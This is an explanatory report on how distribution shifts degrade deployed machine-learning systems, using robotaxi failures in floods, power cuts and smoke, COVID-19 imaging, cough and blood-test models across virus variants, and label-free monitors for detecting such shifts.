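On 20 April 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi was travelling without a passenger in San Antonio, Texas. Two flash flood warnings were in force, and gauges confirmed that water was rising rapidly in low-lying areas, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* (2026). By Waymo's own account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. The flood washed it into Salado Creek but injured nobody, according to Navarro and Clayton's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

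If Waymo's account is right, the vehicle detected the water but made the wrong driving decision. The software can repeat this error on higher-speed roads, where it "may slow but not stop" after it detects such water, according to recall documents quoted in ABC13's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026).

SFist, a San Francisco news site, suggested that Waymo had overcorrected, since some of its earlier cars had stopped in traffic for small puddles. The evidence for those stops is a video on Reddit, and Waymo has not confirmed the link. But the trade-off is real. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep to cross. Stopping is the better choice when

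p × cost of entering deep water > (1 − p) × cost of a needless stop

If entering deep water is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water exceeds about 1%. A needless stop is more dangerous on a fast road, because the car behind may hit the one that stopped. If entering deep water is only 10 times as harmful as stopping there, the threshold rises to about 9%. Software tuned to avoid sudden stops on fast roads could therefore drive into water it had correctly identified as risky. Slowing down is a poor compromise because it does not help once the water is deep enough to lift the car.

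The same day, Waymo restricted its cars at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. Its safety board decided on a recall on 24 April, and the company filed it on 30 April, according to The Next Web (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. The restrictions narrowed the operating domain but did not fix the underlying driving decision. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall (2026), the permanent remedy was still under development. Electrek (2026) reported that Waymo's service in San Antonio was still suspended in mid-May.

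The interim limits on when and where the cars could drive protected them only where someone had foreseen a flood, and they did not hold for long. By 22 May, after videos showed two Waymos stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, the company had suspended service in Dallas and five other cities. It had previously believed it could fix the software without interrupting service, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that at least one car in Atlanta drove into a flooded street after Waymo had issued a software update for the problem.

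Heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November. One Waymo blocked traffic at a flooded intersection beside the Panhandle, a city park, and another sat disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). A third car idled in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside. According to Engadget, the cars seemed unable or unwilling to drive through the water. If they stopped to avoid it, their decision was the opposite of the one in San Antonio, and the weak point was the fallback of stopping in the road, which keeps the passenger out of the flood but blocks other traffic. This may not explain the disabled car, which could have entered the water before it stopped.

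Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m. that day, after cars had got stuck. On 23 November it paused at 4 a.m., before the next storms, after several days of talks with the mayor. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the first halt lasted one day and that Waymo gave no date for the end of the second. Pausing before the rain avoids the danger, but it also means that no taxis run. Seven months after the San Antonio flood, Waymo was still relying on people to decide when its cars should stay off the road.

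Waymo's cars may have kept mishandling school buses, as well as floods, after the company installed corrections. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether a software update from late 2025 had failed to stop the cars from passing school buses that had their red lights flashing. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The date a company installs a correction is therefore only the earliest date the problem could have ended.

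### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, widespread power cuts in San Francisco put out traffic signals, and several Waymo cars stalled in traffic, adding to gridlock in parts of the city. According to SFist, Waymo explained that the cars had all sent requests at the same time to confirm how to proceed at intersections with dark signals, which overwhelmed its remote staff.

Each dark signal looked much as it would on any other day, but there were many more of them, so the event resembled a label shift more than a covariate shift. A car that requests help at a dark signal has presumably detected that the signal is not working and correctly classified the situation as unusual. On Waymo's account, then, perception and the monitor worked, but the fallback failed because staff who could answer occasional requests could not answer a large part of the fleet at once. The cars'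 decision to request help also contributed, since a human driver is supposed to treat a dark signal as a stop sign and then proceed without asking anyone.

Waymo paused its San Francisco service during the outage, according to Engadget. Neither Engadget nor SFist mentions an injury. Neither reports how many cars stalled, how long each one waited or when Waymo changed its procedure, so their accounts don't show how long the correction took. The diagnosis is Waymo's own, and people in the street would have seen the same stalled cars if some had simply failed to recognise the signals.

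A dimmed traffic light can be harder for a vehicle to read than one that is out. In May 2026 a video from Dallas appeared to show a Waymo running a red light, and the company replied that the light "was heavily dimmed", according to the Dallas Observer. If that is why the car drove on, its perception failed and nothing would have prompted it to request help.

### Zoox and smoke

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software in July 2026 because smoke might confuse its vehicles (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). NHTSA had recently called on autonomous vehicle companies to improve how their cars respond in emergencies.

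Unlike most fog, smoke comes in plumes with visible edges, and near a fire it may hide firefighters, hoses and people on foot. A "confused" car might mistake a plume for a solid object and stop in front of a fire engine, or it might fail to see a person inside the plume and keep going. Both would be perception failures, although the first would mostly cause obstruction and the second could kill someone. The car might also recognise smoke correctly and then make a bad choice about whether to enter it, as the Waymo did with water in San Antonio. Perception is the most likely cause, but this case is much less certain than the other three.

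A company may recall software for a fault that it found in testing or after a harmless incident, so a recall does not imply that anyone was hurt. The recall date also does not show how long the software was unreliable, because the fault may have been present since the first version and a correction can reach the cars before or after the announcement.

### What incident reports cannot show

Nine Tesla crashes among millions of cars could be a very low rate or an alarming one. The rate that matters is

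crashes in poor visibility with FSD on ÷ miles driven in poor visibility with FSD on

Nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles its vehicles have driven in these weather conditions. If the total is 10 million, nine crashes amount to 0.9 per million miles. If it is a billion, the rate is 0.009. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, but not for mileage by weather, so even a complete answer would not supply this figure.

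The nine crashes also cannot show how often the monitor works. Suppose it warns drivers in time on 99 of every 100 foggy journeys, and every driver warned in time avoids a crash. All the crashes then come from the remaining journeys, so an investigator who reads only crash files will find a late or missing alert in every one. The same would be true if the monitor worked on only half of all foggy journeys. NHTSA's finding that alerts came too late is serious, since one person died, and it is good evidence about those crashes. It does not establish a failure rate, so the agency has asked Tesla how often the monitor correctly detected poor visibility, missed it or raised a false alarm.

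The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Near misses are even harder to count because they produce no crash reports. If the monitor gives no warning in fog but the driver sees the fog and brakes in time, the monitor has failed just as badly as it would have in a crash.

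Even when a crash is reported, the report may not show whether the driver or the system was driving at impact. Makers must report a fatal crash if a driver-assistance system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the driver may already have taken over. UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* (2026), which relays reporting by Electrek, describes an August 2026 crash in New Jersey where this is still unresolved. Tesla withheld the crash description and software version as confidential, and said it had learned of the crash from the media.

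Most of the file on FSD in poor visibility is also closed to the public. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* (2026) reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the investigation were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, published in November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) again questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Those three crashes should not be added to the nine without evidence that poor visibility played a part.

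For robotaxis, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Passers-by are more likely to film and post a video of a driverless car stuck in a puddle than of an ordinary car in the same puddle. News reports about stalled Waymos are therefore weak evidence that they stall more often than other cars.

The hardest question to answer from these records is whether a human driver would have done better. Waymo says its cars outperform comparable human drivers and sharply reduce injury crashes. A company-backed study found significantly lower crash rates over tens of millions of miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo recalls its fleet of robotaxis* (2026), and a Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymos injured nobody. These results favour Waymo, but an average over all driving can hide poor performance in rare conditions. A company that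 parks its cars before a storm also keeps some of the most dangerous miles out of its record, while many human drivers stay on the road.

People also misjudge floods. Rescuers made at least one swift-water rescue near San Antonio's airport on the day the Waymo was swept away, although FOX Weather does not report whether it involved a motorist. Glare and fog impair human eyes as well as cameras. The Tesla crashes are even less useful for comparing FSD with human drivers, because each car already had a person responsible for watching the road, and someone who has been relying on it may react more slowly than someone who has been steering all along. A fair comparison would need the crash rate of unaided drivers on similar roads in equally bad visibility.

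## Did new virus variants break medical imaging models?

The evidence does not show that a new COVID-19 variant broke a medical imaging model, but there is too little data on Omicron to rule it out. At the University of Chicago, a chest X-ray model did much worse on a later group of patients than in its original test. But it did just as badly on patients in that group who were X-rayed before the main variants arrived.

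Unlike crash reports, hospital records let researchers calculate a model's error rate and compare it between periods, because laboratory tests show which patients were infected, including those the model classified correctly.

### How a variant could change the task

Tsuchiya, Yonamine and colleagues (2023) report in *Survey on chest CT findings in COVID-19 patients in Okinawa, Japan* that the Omicron variant made up 90% of infections in Okinawa about two weeks after it was first detected there in December 2021. They collected the results of chest CT scans, which build cross-sections from many X-rays, from 11 hospitals for patients who had tested positive for the virus.

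| | Delta wave (July to September 2021) | Omicron wave (January to March 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients scanned | 1,944 | 1,177 |
| Share of Okinawa's recorded cases | 7.1% | 2.1% |
| Scan typical of COVID-19 | 65.3% | 16.1% |
| Scan typical of another infection | 1.9% | 13.6% |
| No sign of pneumonia | 14.3% | 50.0% |
| Needed a breathing tube | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Died | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Residents with two vaccine doses as the wave began | 12.2% | 68.9% |

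How much this matters depends on what the model is supposed to detect. A clear scan is still correctly labelled "no pneumonia" by a model that detects pneumonia, but if the model is meant to detect infection, a clear scan has become more likely to come from an infected patient, which is a concept shift.

Some of the resulting loss is unavoidable. If the uninfected people in a test all have clear lungs, even a model that detects every abnormal lung without false alarms would rank an infected patient with clear lungs above an uninfected person only half the time, by chance. Its AUC would be 0.93 if 14% of infected patients had clear lungs and 0.75 if 50% did, and retraining on the same kind of image would not raise it.

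Many more people had been vaccinated by the second wave, so the virus was not the only thing that had changed. Wada, Li and colleagues found milder pneumonia on the scans of vaccinated patients in both the Delta and Omicron periods (*COVID-19 Vaccination reduced pneumonia severity*). Treatment started before a scan can also change what the scan shows.

Three of the 11 Okinawa hospitals also narrowed their criteria for scanning patients, and the average age of scanned patients rose from 52 to 63. Narrower criteria should have selected sicker patients, but the share with pneumonia still fell. The change in criteria probably made the difference between the waves look smaller than it was, though this doesn't establish how much of the difference came from vaccination.

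Studies elsewhere found a similar change in the lungs. *Dominant CT Patterns and Immune Responses during the Early Infection Phases* reports lung lesions in 33% of Omicron patients, compared with 55% of patients with Delta or earlier variants. *A Pictorial Essay Describing the CT Imaging Features of COVID-19 Cases* reports that when Omicron affected the lungs, the damage tended to be around the airways instead of at the lungs' outer edges. A model that had learned to detect patches at the edges could miss this damage.

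Hospital cases did not always get milder in later waves. *Predicting severe COVID-19 disease in adults* reports that the share of COVID-19 inpatients with severe disease at a Lithuanian hospital rose from 43.6% in the first wave to 93.8% in the second, then fell to 87.1% in the third. Severe pneumonia is easier to see, so a model's score could rise from one wave to the next even if the model had not improved.

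### The chest X-ray model in Chicago

*Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues, 2023) tested a frozen model on two groups of patients from the same hospital. The model predicts from a chest X-ray whether a patient had tested positive for COVID-19. An earlier team had trained and tuned it on 7,888 patients and tested it on 1,972 others, using X-rays taken by early February 2021. The later test set had 5,893 patients and ran from March 2020 to 1 January 2022, so it overlapped with the original dates. Shenouda and colleagues selected and processed its images the same way as before.

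The model's AUC was 0.76 on the original test set (95% interval 0.73 to 0.79) and 0.67 on the later one (0.65 to 0.70). A hospital that saw only this drop might well have blamed Delta or Omicron.

To check this, the researchers looked at the 1,737 patients in the later set whose X-rays were taken within the original date range. The AUC for this group was 0.66 (0.62 to 0.70). They also split both sets by the variant dominant in Chicago at the time.

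| Dominant variant | Original test set: AUC (95% interval) | Patients (share infected) | Later test set: AUC (95% interval) | Patients (share infected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original strain, to December 2020 | 0.77 (0.73–0.80) | 1,782 (15.9%) | 0.67 (0.62–0.71) | 1,552 (14.4%) |
| Alpha, January to June 2021 | 0.65 (0.52–0.79) | 190 (11.1%) | 0.68 (0.65–0.72) | 2,827 (10%) |
| Delta, July to November 2021 | none | 0 | 0.71 (0.66–0.76) | 1,320 (11.6%) |
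| Omicron, from December 2021 | none | 0 | 0.63 (0.54–0.71) | 194 (36.6%) |

The original-strain row is the strongest evidence that the variants did not cause the overall drop. The virus, the hospital and the period were the same in both sets, yet the AUC differed by 0.10. If the variants had caused the drop, the model should have scored about 0.77 on the later set's original-strain patients and lower on the rest. Instead, it scored 0.67 on the original-strain patients, slightly higher on Alpha patients and highest on Delta patients.

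Omicron may still have lowered the model's accuracy. The Omicron group's AUC of 0.63 was the lowest in the table, but its interval is wide enough to include both a large loss and no loss. The group covers a single month, and scientists had first isolated Omicron only in late November, so some of these patients probably had Delta. The group is also too small to explain the overall result, since it contained only about 71 of the later set's 731 infected patients. If the model had ranked those 71 no better than chance and everyone else as well as in the original test, the AUC would have fallen only to about 0.73.

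Shenouda and colleagues also looked for other explanations:

- **Vaccination.** Among unvaccinated patients alone, the AUC was still 0.76 in the original set and 0.67 in the later one.
- **Severity.** A separate program rated how abnormal each X-ray looked, and its average ratings did not differ significantly between the sets. The model did worse on the later set at low, medium and high ratings alike.
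- **Equipment.** In the later set, the AUC was 0.68 on portable X-ray machines and 0.69 on fixed ones.
- **Age and sex.** Median ages were 56 and 59. The AUC was lower in the later set for both men (0.65) and women (0.69) than the 0.76 that each had in the original.

The researchers suggest that the model had overfitted, meaning that it had learned details of its training data that do not hold for other patients. Memorising individual patients can't be the whole explanation, because the original test patients were also new to the model. But they were drawn at random from the same collection as the training patients, so an unrecorded difference between that collection and the later one would explain why the model did well on the original test patients and badly on the later ones. A lucky split of the original data might have added to the gap, though chance alone would rarely produce one this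 large.

The model gave more of the original patients scores near 0 or 1, which suggests that the original set contained more obvious cases. The researchers could not say why. The model was also sensitive to small changes in image processing. When the researchers cropped the lungs from full-size images instead of shrunken ones, the AUC on the original test set fell from 0.76 to 0.74, and for a version that combined two types of X-ray image it fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

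Shenouda and colleagues studied this model to learn how well such models generalize to new patients, and did not intend it for clinical use.

### Imaging models in hospitals and in recent research

A similar model ran live in 12 Minnesota hospitals from November 2020 (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021, *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray*, preprint). It scored each new X-ray and wrote the result into the patient's electronic record, for investigation only. Its AUC was 0.70 both in the first week and from January to mid-March 2021. The study ended before Delta and Omicron, so it did not measure the model's performance on either variant.

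The model's AUC had been 0.80 on X-rays from July 2020, before it went live. The July test included all adult chest X-rays, while the live system scored only patients whose infection was not already known. That difference in patients could explain the drop even if the virus had not changed. The model also performed poorly on mild disease from the start, and half of the infected patients scored 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

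*Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* reports an AUC of 0.95 on live data for another X-ray model, which was used in routine clinical work at a national COVID-19 screening facility. The model moved abnormal X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. Its task was to detect pneumonia, not infection, so a negative result for an infected patient with clear lungs would not have counted as an error. A single AUC for the whole live period does not show whether accuracy changed from one variant to the next.

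In a more recent study, *AI-Supported Semiquantitative CT Characterization of COVID-19 Pneumonia*, Schmidberger, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran a research-only program on CT scans of 255 infected patients in Ulm, Germany. They identified the variants by genetic analysis instead of guessing them from the date. The program assigned an average COVID-19 probability of 0.80 for the original strain, 0.85 for Alpha and 0.88 for Delta, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

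These scores give no sign that Alpha or Delta made pneumonia harder for the program to recognise. But every patient was infected, so the study could not measure false alarms or calculate an AUC. A program that gave every scan a score of 1 would have done even better on this measure. The scans ended in December 2021, and the comparison did not include Omicron. The program's other task was to outline the damaged parts of the lungs, and readers had to correct its outlines in all 221 scans for which they assessed the corrections.

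*COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using Medical Images* (Dharmik, 2025) describes an X-ray and CT model as "mutation-resilient" and reports 98% accuracy. Dharmik argues that mutations can stop a laboratory test from recognising the virus, while an image model detects lung damage. The point about laboratory tests is correct, but the Okinawa scans show that the lung damage can change too.

The accuracy figure also does not show whether new variants broke the model. Dharmik pooled images from nine public sources and does not describe labelling them by variant. Some sources supplied only infected patients and others only healthy ones, so a model could score well by recognising where an image came from. Sun and colleagues' model had an AUC above 0.95 on public collections but 0.70 in their hospitals.

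Commercial programs are harder to assess because their makers often do not publish how they trained them. *A comparison of CXR-CAD software to radiologists in identifying COVID-19* tested two such programs on chest X-rays from Malawi and Zambia. One did about as well as a radiologist and the other did worse. Without the training details, outsiders cannot tell whether a variant, the local population or something else explains the difference.

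### When the share of infected patients changes

A variant can also change the share of X-ray patients who are infected. In the later Chicago set, 12.4% of patients were infected overall, compared with 36.6% in December 2021. If the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients each look the same as before, the change is a pure label shift.

Take a model with 80% sensitivity, so it flags 80% of infected patients, and 90% specificity, so it clears 90% of uninfected ones. With prevalence π, the share of patients who are infected, the share of positive results that are correct is

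0.8π / (0.8π + 0.1(1 − π))

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 patients. Its last column adds a hypothetical variant that leaves the lungs clear in more patients, which lowers sensitivity to 50%.

| Per 1,000 patients | 12% infected | 37% infected | 37% infected, sensitivity 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected patients flagged | 96 | 296 | 185 |
| Uninfected patients flagged | 88 | 63 | 63 |
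| Positive results that are correct | 52% | 82% | 75% |
| Infected patients missed | 24 | 74 | 185 |
| Negative results that are wrong | 3% | 12% | 25% |

The AUC is the same in the first two columns, as in the earlier example of two clinics. But a positive result has become much more trustworthy and a negative result much less trustworthy. A doctor who kept sending patients with a negative result to an ordinary ward would now send three times as many infected patients there.

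In the last column, the model misses half of all infected patients, but 75% of its positive results are correct, up from 52% before the wave. A hospital that followed up only the patients its model flagged would mistake this harmful shift for an improvement. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* investigates whether such a shift can be detected from the images alone, using X-rays from before and after COVID-19 emerged.

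Prevalence can also fall, as it did in the Minnesota hospitals, where it dropped from 20.4% in the first week to 4.8% in early 2021 while the AUC stayed at 0.70. At the example's sensitivity and specificity, the share of positive results that were correct would have dropped from 67% to 29%.

If the shift is purely a label shift, a hospital that knows the new prevalence can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it:

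new odds = old odds × [π(new) / (1 − π(new))] ÷ [π(old) / (1 − π(old))]

When prevalence rises from 12% to 37%, the odds of infection increase by a factor of 4.3, so an X-ray that the model correctly gave a 30% chance before the wave should now get 65%. During the pandemic, hospitals could estimate prevalence from their laboratory tests. But the correction assumes that infected patients still look the same, so it would not repair the loss in the last column.

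### A cough classifier and a blood-test model

The largest reported drop across variants comes from a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from cough recordings. In *Limitations of the Cough Sound-Based COVID-19 Diagnosis Artificial Intelligence Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained it on recordings that volunteers sent to a University of Cambridge app between April 2020 and April 2021. Its AUC was 0.93 on other recordings from the app. On a second collection, Coswara, its AUC was 0.83 in the Alpha period, 0.77 in Delta and 0.55, close to chance, in Omicron.

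Omicron could plausibly have caused a drop, because patients had more cold-like symptoms, such as sneezing and a blocked nose. The Cambridge recordings also ran into the Alpha period, so the first part of the decline, from 0.93 to 0.83, may instead reflect the move to a different collection. But the model scored 0.92 on a third collection, from 2020, so a new collection did not always reduce its accuracy.

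The fall from 0.83 to 0.55 is harder to dismiss because it occurred within Coswara, but the contributors could have changed along with the virus. If most uninfected contributors were healthy in the early recordings and had ordinary colds in the later ones, the task would have become harder even with the original strain. *Evaluating Listening Performance for COVID-19 Detection by Clinicians and Machine Learning*, which also used crowdsourced recordings, notes that contributors report their own infection status and that their language may affect a model's predictions. Kim and colleagues assigned variants by date. Their main text gives neither patient counts nor confidence intervals for the three periods, so the precision of the 0.55 is unknown.

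A model based on blood tests showed no drop in performance during Omicron. It uses a patient's age and nine routine blood measurements to predict how severe COVID-19 will become. Its developers trained it on American and Spanish patients from before Omicron. *Concordance and generalization of an AI algorithm with real-world clinical data* (Yilmaz, Sezer and colleagues, 2024) tested it on inpatients in Ankara. Its concordance, roughly the probability that it gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients does worse, was 0.79 for 366 patients before Omicron and 0.81 for 272 patients during Omicron. Yilmaz and colleagues concluded that the model was still valid.

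That conclusion holds only for people ill enough to be in hospital. About 20% of the patients died in the earlier period and 23% in the Omicron period, so the patients admitted were similarly ill in both periods even if Omicron was milder in the population. Yilmaz and colleagues did not account for vaccination, treatment or other illnesses. They argue that the blood measurements may already reflect the effects of vaccines and drugs, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Five of them worked for Siemens Healthineers, which developed the model.

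The model's concordance varied much more between hospitals than between variants. It was 0.71 on test patients from the model's development data, 0.64 in an earlier external test, and about 0.80 in Ankara. A study that took its pre-Omicron patients from one hospital and its Omicron patients from another could easily have reported a large effect of the variant, in either direction.

The two models had different tasks, so their results do not show that blood tests are more robust than coughs. The cough model had to distinguish infected people from everyone else, which becomes harder if the disease starts to resemble a cold. The blood model covered only patients already known to be infected. Several of its measurements capture signs of kidney or heart damage, which can still indicate a poor prognosis whatever the variant.

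### Separating a variant from its date

Each variant largely replaced the one before it, so comparing variants usually also means comparing dates. Vaccination, treatment and the choice of patients to scan changed over the same months. Schmidberger and colleagues point out that statistical adjustment cannot reliably separate the effects of variant and date when the two overlap almost completely, as they did in Ulm.

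The clearest comparison would use patients scanned at the same hospital in weeks when two variants were both circulating. Researchers would need to identify each infected patient's variant by genetic analysis and include uninfected patients from the same weeks to calculate an AUC for each variant. The patients compared would also need similar vaccination histories and reasons for the scan.

A variant that takes over fast enough to be a sudden shift leaves few patients for this comparison. Omicron took over in Okinawa in about two weeks. Even at the average pace of the wave that followed, the 11 hospitals together would have scanned only about 250 infected patients in that time, or about 125 per variant if they were evenly split. The Omicron group in Chicago had about 71 infected patients, and its interval ran from 0.54 to 0.71. More hospitals would narrow the interval, provided that researchers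 compared the variants within each hospital before combining the results.

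## Can the shift be noticed in time without labels?

A monitor without labels can usually detect a large change in the images from a few hundred X-rays or, in theory, a few seconds of video. It is much harder to tell whether the change has raised the model's error. The researchers in Chicago could check their X-ray model against laboratory results, but a car that enters fog gets no labels, and a hospital may wait days or months for them. Until labels arrive, a monitor can use only the images and the model's internal features and outputs.

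### Confidence after a shift

The cheapest warning would be a drop in the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a score z for each class and usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(c) = e^z(c) / [e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(K)]

Here K is the number of classes. The probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes the developers chose, even when an image resembles nothing in the training data. The model's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. It depends only on how far the top score leads the others, and a shift can widen or narrow that lead.

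In the earlier example of stored normalisation statistics, fog lowered a pedestrian's score from 2 to −1. If fog thickens gradually, the score passes through 0, where the model gives each answer 50%. A monitor that looks for low confidence would raise an alarm in this light fog. In thick fog, when the score reaches −3, the model is 95% confident that nobody is there, so the monitor would miss the error.

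Calibration usually gets worse after a shift. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness, and ran them through two frozen classifiers. Calibration error rose in 38 of the 60 combinations and fell in the other 22. It can fall even when the model is wrong more often, if the shift lowers an overconfident model's confidence by more than its accuracy.

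On street scenes, confidence has been a weak signal even for dense fog. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the outputs of a DeepLabv3+ segmentation network trained on Cityscapes could separate clear images from artificially fogged ones. They measured this by AUC, here the probability that a random foggy image gets a more suspicious score than a random clear one. The AUC was 0.64 for entropy and 0.49, no better than chance, for energy, another score computed from the outputs. With the alarm set to let 95% of clear images pass, entropy missed 90% of the foggy ones. The ACDC results showed that real fog harms this kind of network.

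### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images

Confidence can still be useful if engineers first learn how it relates to accuracy. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 labelled test images right, and its confidence is above 0.7 for 950 of the 1,000. The engineers can then use the share of images above 0.7 to estimate accuracy. If 800 of the next 1,000 unlabelled images exceed the threshold, the estimate is 80%. That estimate is correct only if confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as it did in testing.

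Every estimator of this kind needs some such assumption, and for each one there are plausible shifts that break it.

| Basis of the estimate | Assumption | A shift that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The model stays calibrated | Fog in which 90% confidence goes with 60% accuracy |
| Share of images above a confidence threshold | Confidence separates right from wrong answers as it did in testing | Thick fog in which the model is confident that nobody is on the road |
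| Agreement between separately trained models | The models make different mistakes | Rain that dulls the shiny paint by which all of them recognise buses |
| Distance between the new images and the training images | A larger distance means a larger loss | A new scanner that changes every image but none of the model's answers |
| Class frequencies inferred from the outputs | Each class looks the same as before | A virus variant that leaves more infected patients with clear lungs |
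| A second model that predicts the first one's errors | Wrongly flagged inputs do not become more common | An influx of images that look difficult but that the model handles well |

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) point out that most of these estimators rely on correlations that do not hold everywhere, so they may work well in a given setting but cannot offer guarantees.

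Badea and colleagues tested how well such signals predict harm. Their main measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the disease is present, 0 if not). They fitted a simple formula to nine families of alteration on one classifier, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth family on the other classifier. When the signal was the change in average output probability, the predictions were off by 0.0068 on average, compared with 0.0148 for predicting the average harm every time.

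The same signal did worse than that simple guess at predicting drops in AUC, which a signal from the internal features predicted best. This makes sense because the two measures respond to different faults. If darker images add the same amount to every patient's score, the probabilities become wrong, but the ranking of patients doesn't change, so neither does the AUC. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error matters before choosing a signal to monitor.

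Engineers can also reproduce the shift on old data that already has labels. For example, a hospital whose new machine produces darker X-rays could darken its labelled archive by the same amount and count the model's errors. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method of this kind for deployed models in general. However, the engineers have to know what caused the change. Darker images could come from the machine or from a different group of patients, and the two would affect the model differently. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating changes in the population from faults in the data generally improved the estimates of accuracy.

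### Monitors of inputs, features and outputs

Most monitors compare recent data with a reference set from a period when the model worked well, without trying to estimate accuracy. They raise an alarm if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. The comparison can use the images, the model's internal features or its outputs.

Each of Badea and colleagues' monitors measures the distance between the average features of 200 reference X-rays and those of 200 new ones. It then pools all 400 and, 999 times, splits them at random into two groups of 200 and measures the distance again. The monitor raises an alarm if no more than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original distance.

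This test raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations of classifier and alteration when applied to a summary of the model's features, and in 52% when applied to the model's output scores. On unaltered images, both monitors raised false alarms in 3 to 7% of trials. The feature monitor did far better by these measures, but some of its alarms may be for changes that make no difference to patients.

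To test this, the researchers changed the features in ways that could not affect any output. A classifier's last layer computes its scores z from the features h as

z = Wh + b

where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = z, so every score stays the same. Such changes are easy to find. These classifiers have 1,024 features and 18 outputs, and 1,013 of the 1,024 independent directions in which the features can move have no effect on the outputs. The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six of these tests, and the output monitor in none. The feature alarms were correct about the data but gave no information about harm.

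A feature monitor can also miss a harmful shift. The researchers repeated the experiment with two newer networks but shifted all the output scores by a fixed amount, which worsened the Brier score. The output monitor caught the four largest of the six shifts, and the feature monitor caught none. A hospital that ran both monitors would at least know which part of the system had changed, and so whether to inspect the scanner or check the model's outputs first.

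The alterations were artificial, and the two original classifiers had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. The newer networks reached about 0.77 and gave the same result for alterations that don't change the outputs, so weak classifiers are unlikely to explain that result.

The best evidence from a real shift comes from *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. Kore and colleagues examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They tested monitoring the images, the classifier's outputs, and both together. The combined monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay. Meanwhile, the classifier's AUC, averaged over 14 findings such as pneumonia, hardly changed.

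The pandemic may therefore have been a shift that was easy to detect but did little harm to this model. But an average over 14 findings can barely change even when performance on one of them drops, and Kore and colleagues found that scores for single findings changed more under simulated shifts than the averages did. Their labels were also extracted from radiologists' reports by a program, so the pandemic could have affected the labels too if it changed how radiologists wrote.

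Such a monitor needs many images, which limits how quickly it can detect a shift. When the researchers simulated an influx of male patients, the combined monitor could not detect an influx of any size with 500 images in each set. With 4,000 images, it detected the change once the extra men made up 40% of the new set. A hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day would need 20 days to collect 4,000. Sensitivity also varied between groups for reasons the researchers could not explain. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took an extra 30%.

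Kore and colleagues did not correct their tests for repeated use. At the usual 5% threshold, a hospital that ran one test a month would get a false alarm about every 20 months, or about every three weeks if it tested daily.

### Monitors for a car's camera

A car cannot wait for hundreds of images from different scenes, so Keser and colleagues tested monitors that check one image at a time. Each monitor passes the image through a large pretrained network, which converts it to several hundred or more features. A second program has learned which combinations of features are common in the training images and raises an alarm for unusual ones. The version that worked best was a normalising flow, a network that estimates how probable each combination is.

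The researchers set each alarm so that 95% of ordinary images passed, then counted how many shifted images also passed. The table compares the best-performing network, a version of Grounding DINO, with a large DINOv2 network. Both used a normalising flow.

| Condition | Missed with Grounding DINO | Missed with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thin artificial fog | 36% | 88% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 70% |
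| Artificial lens flare | 5% | 80% |
| Artificial drops on the lens | 0% | 37% |
| Real fog, night and snow (ACDC) | 2–8% | 38–59% |
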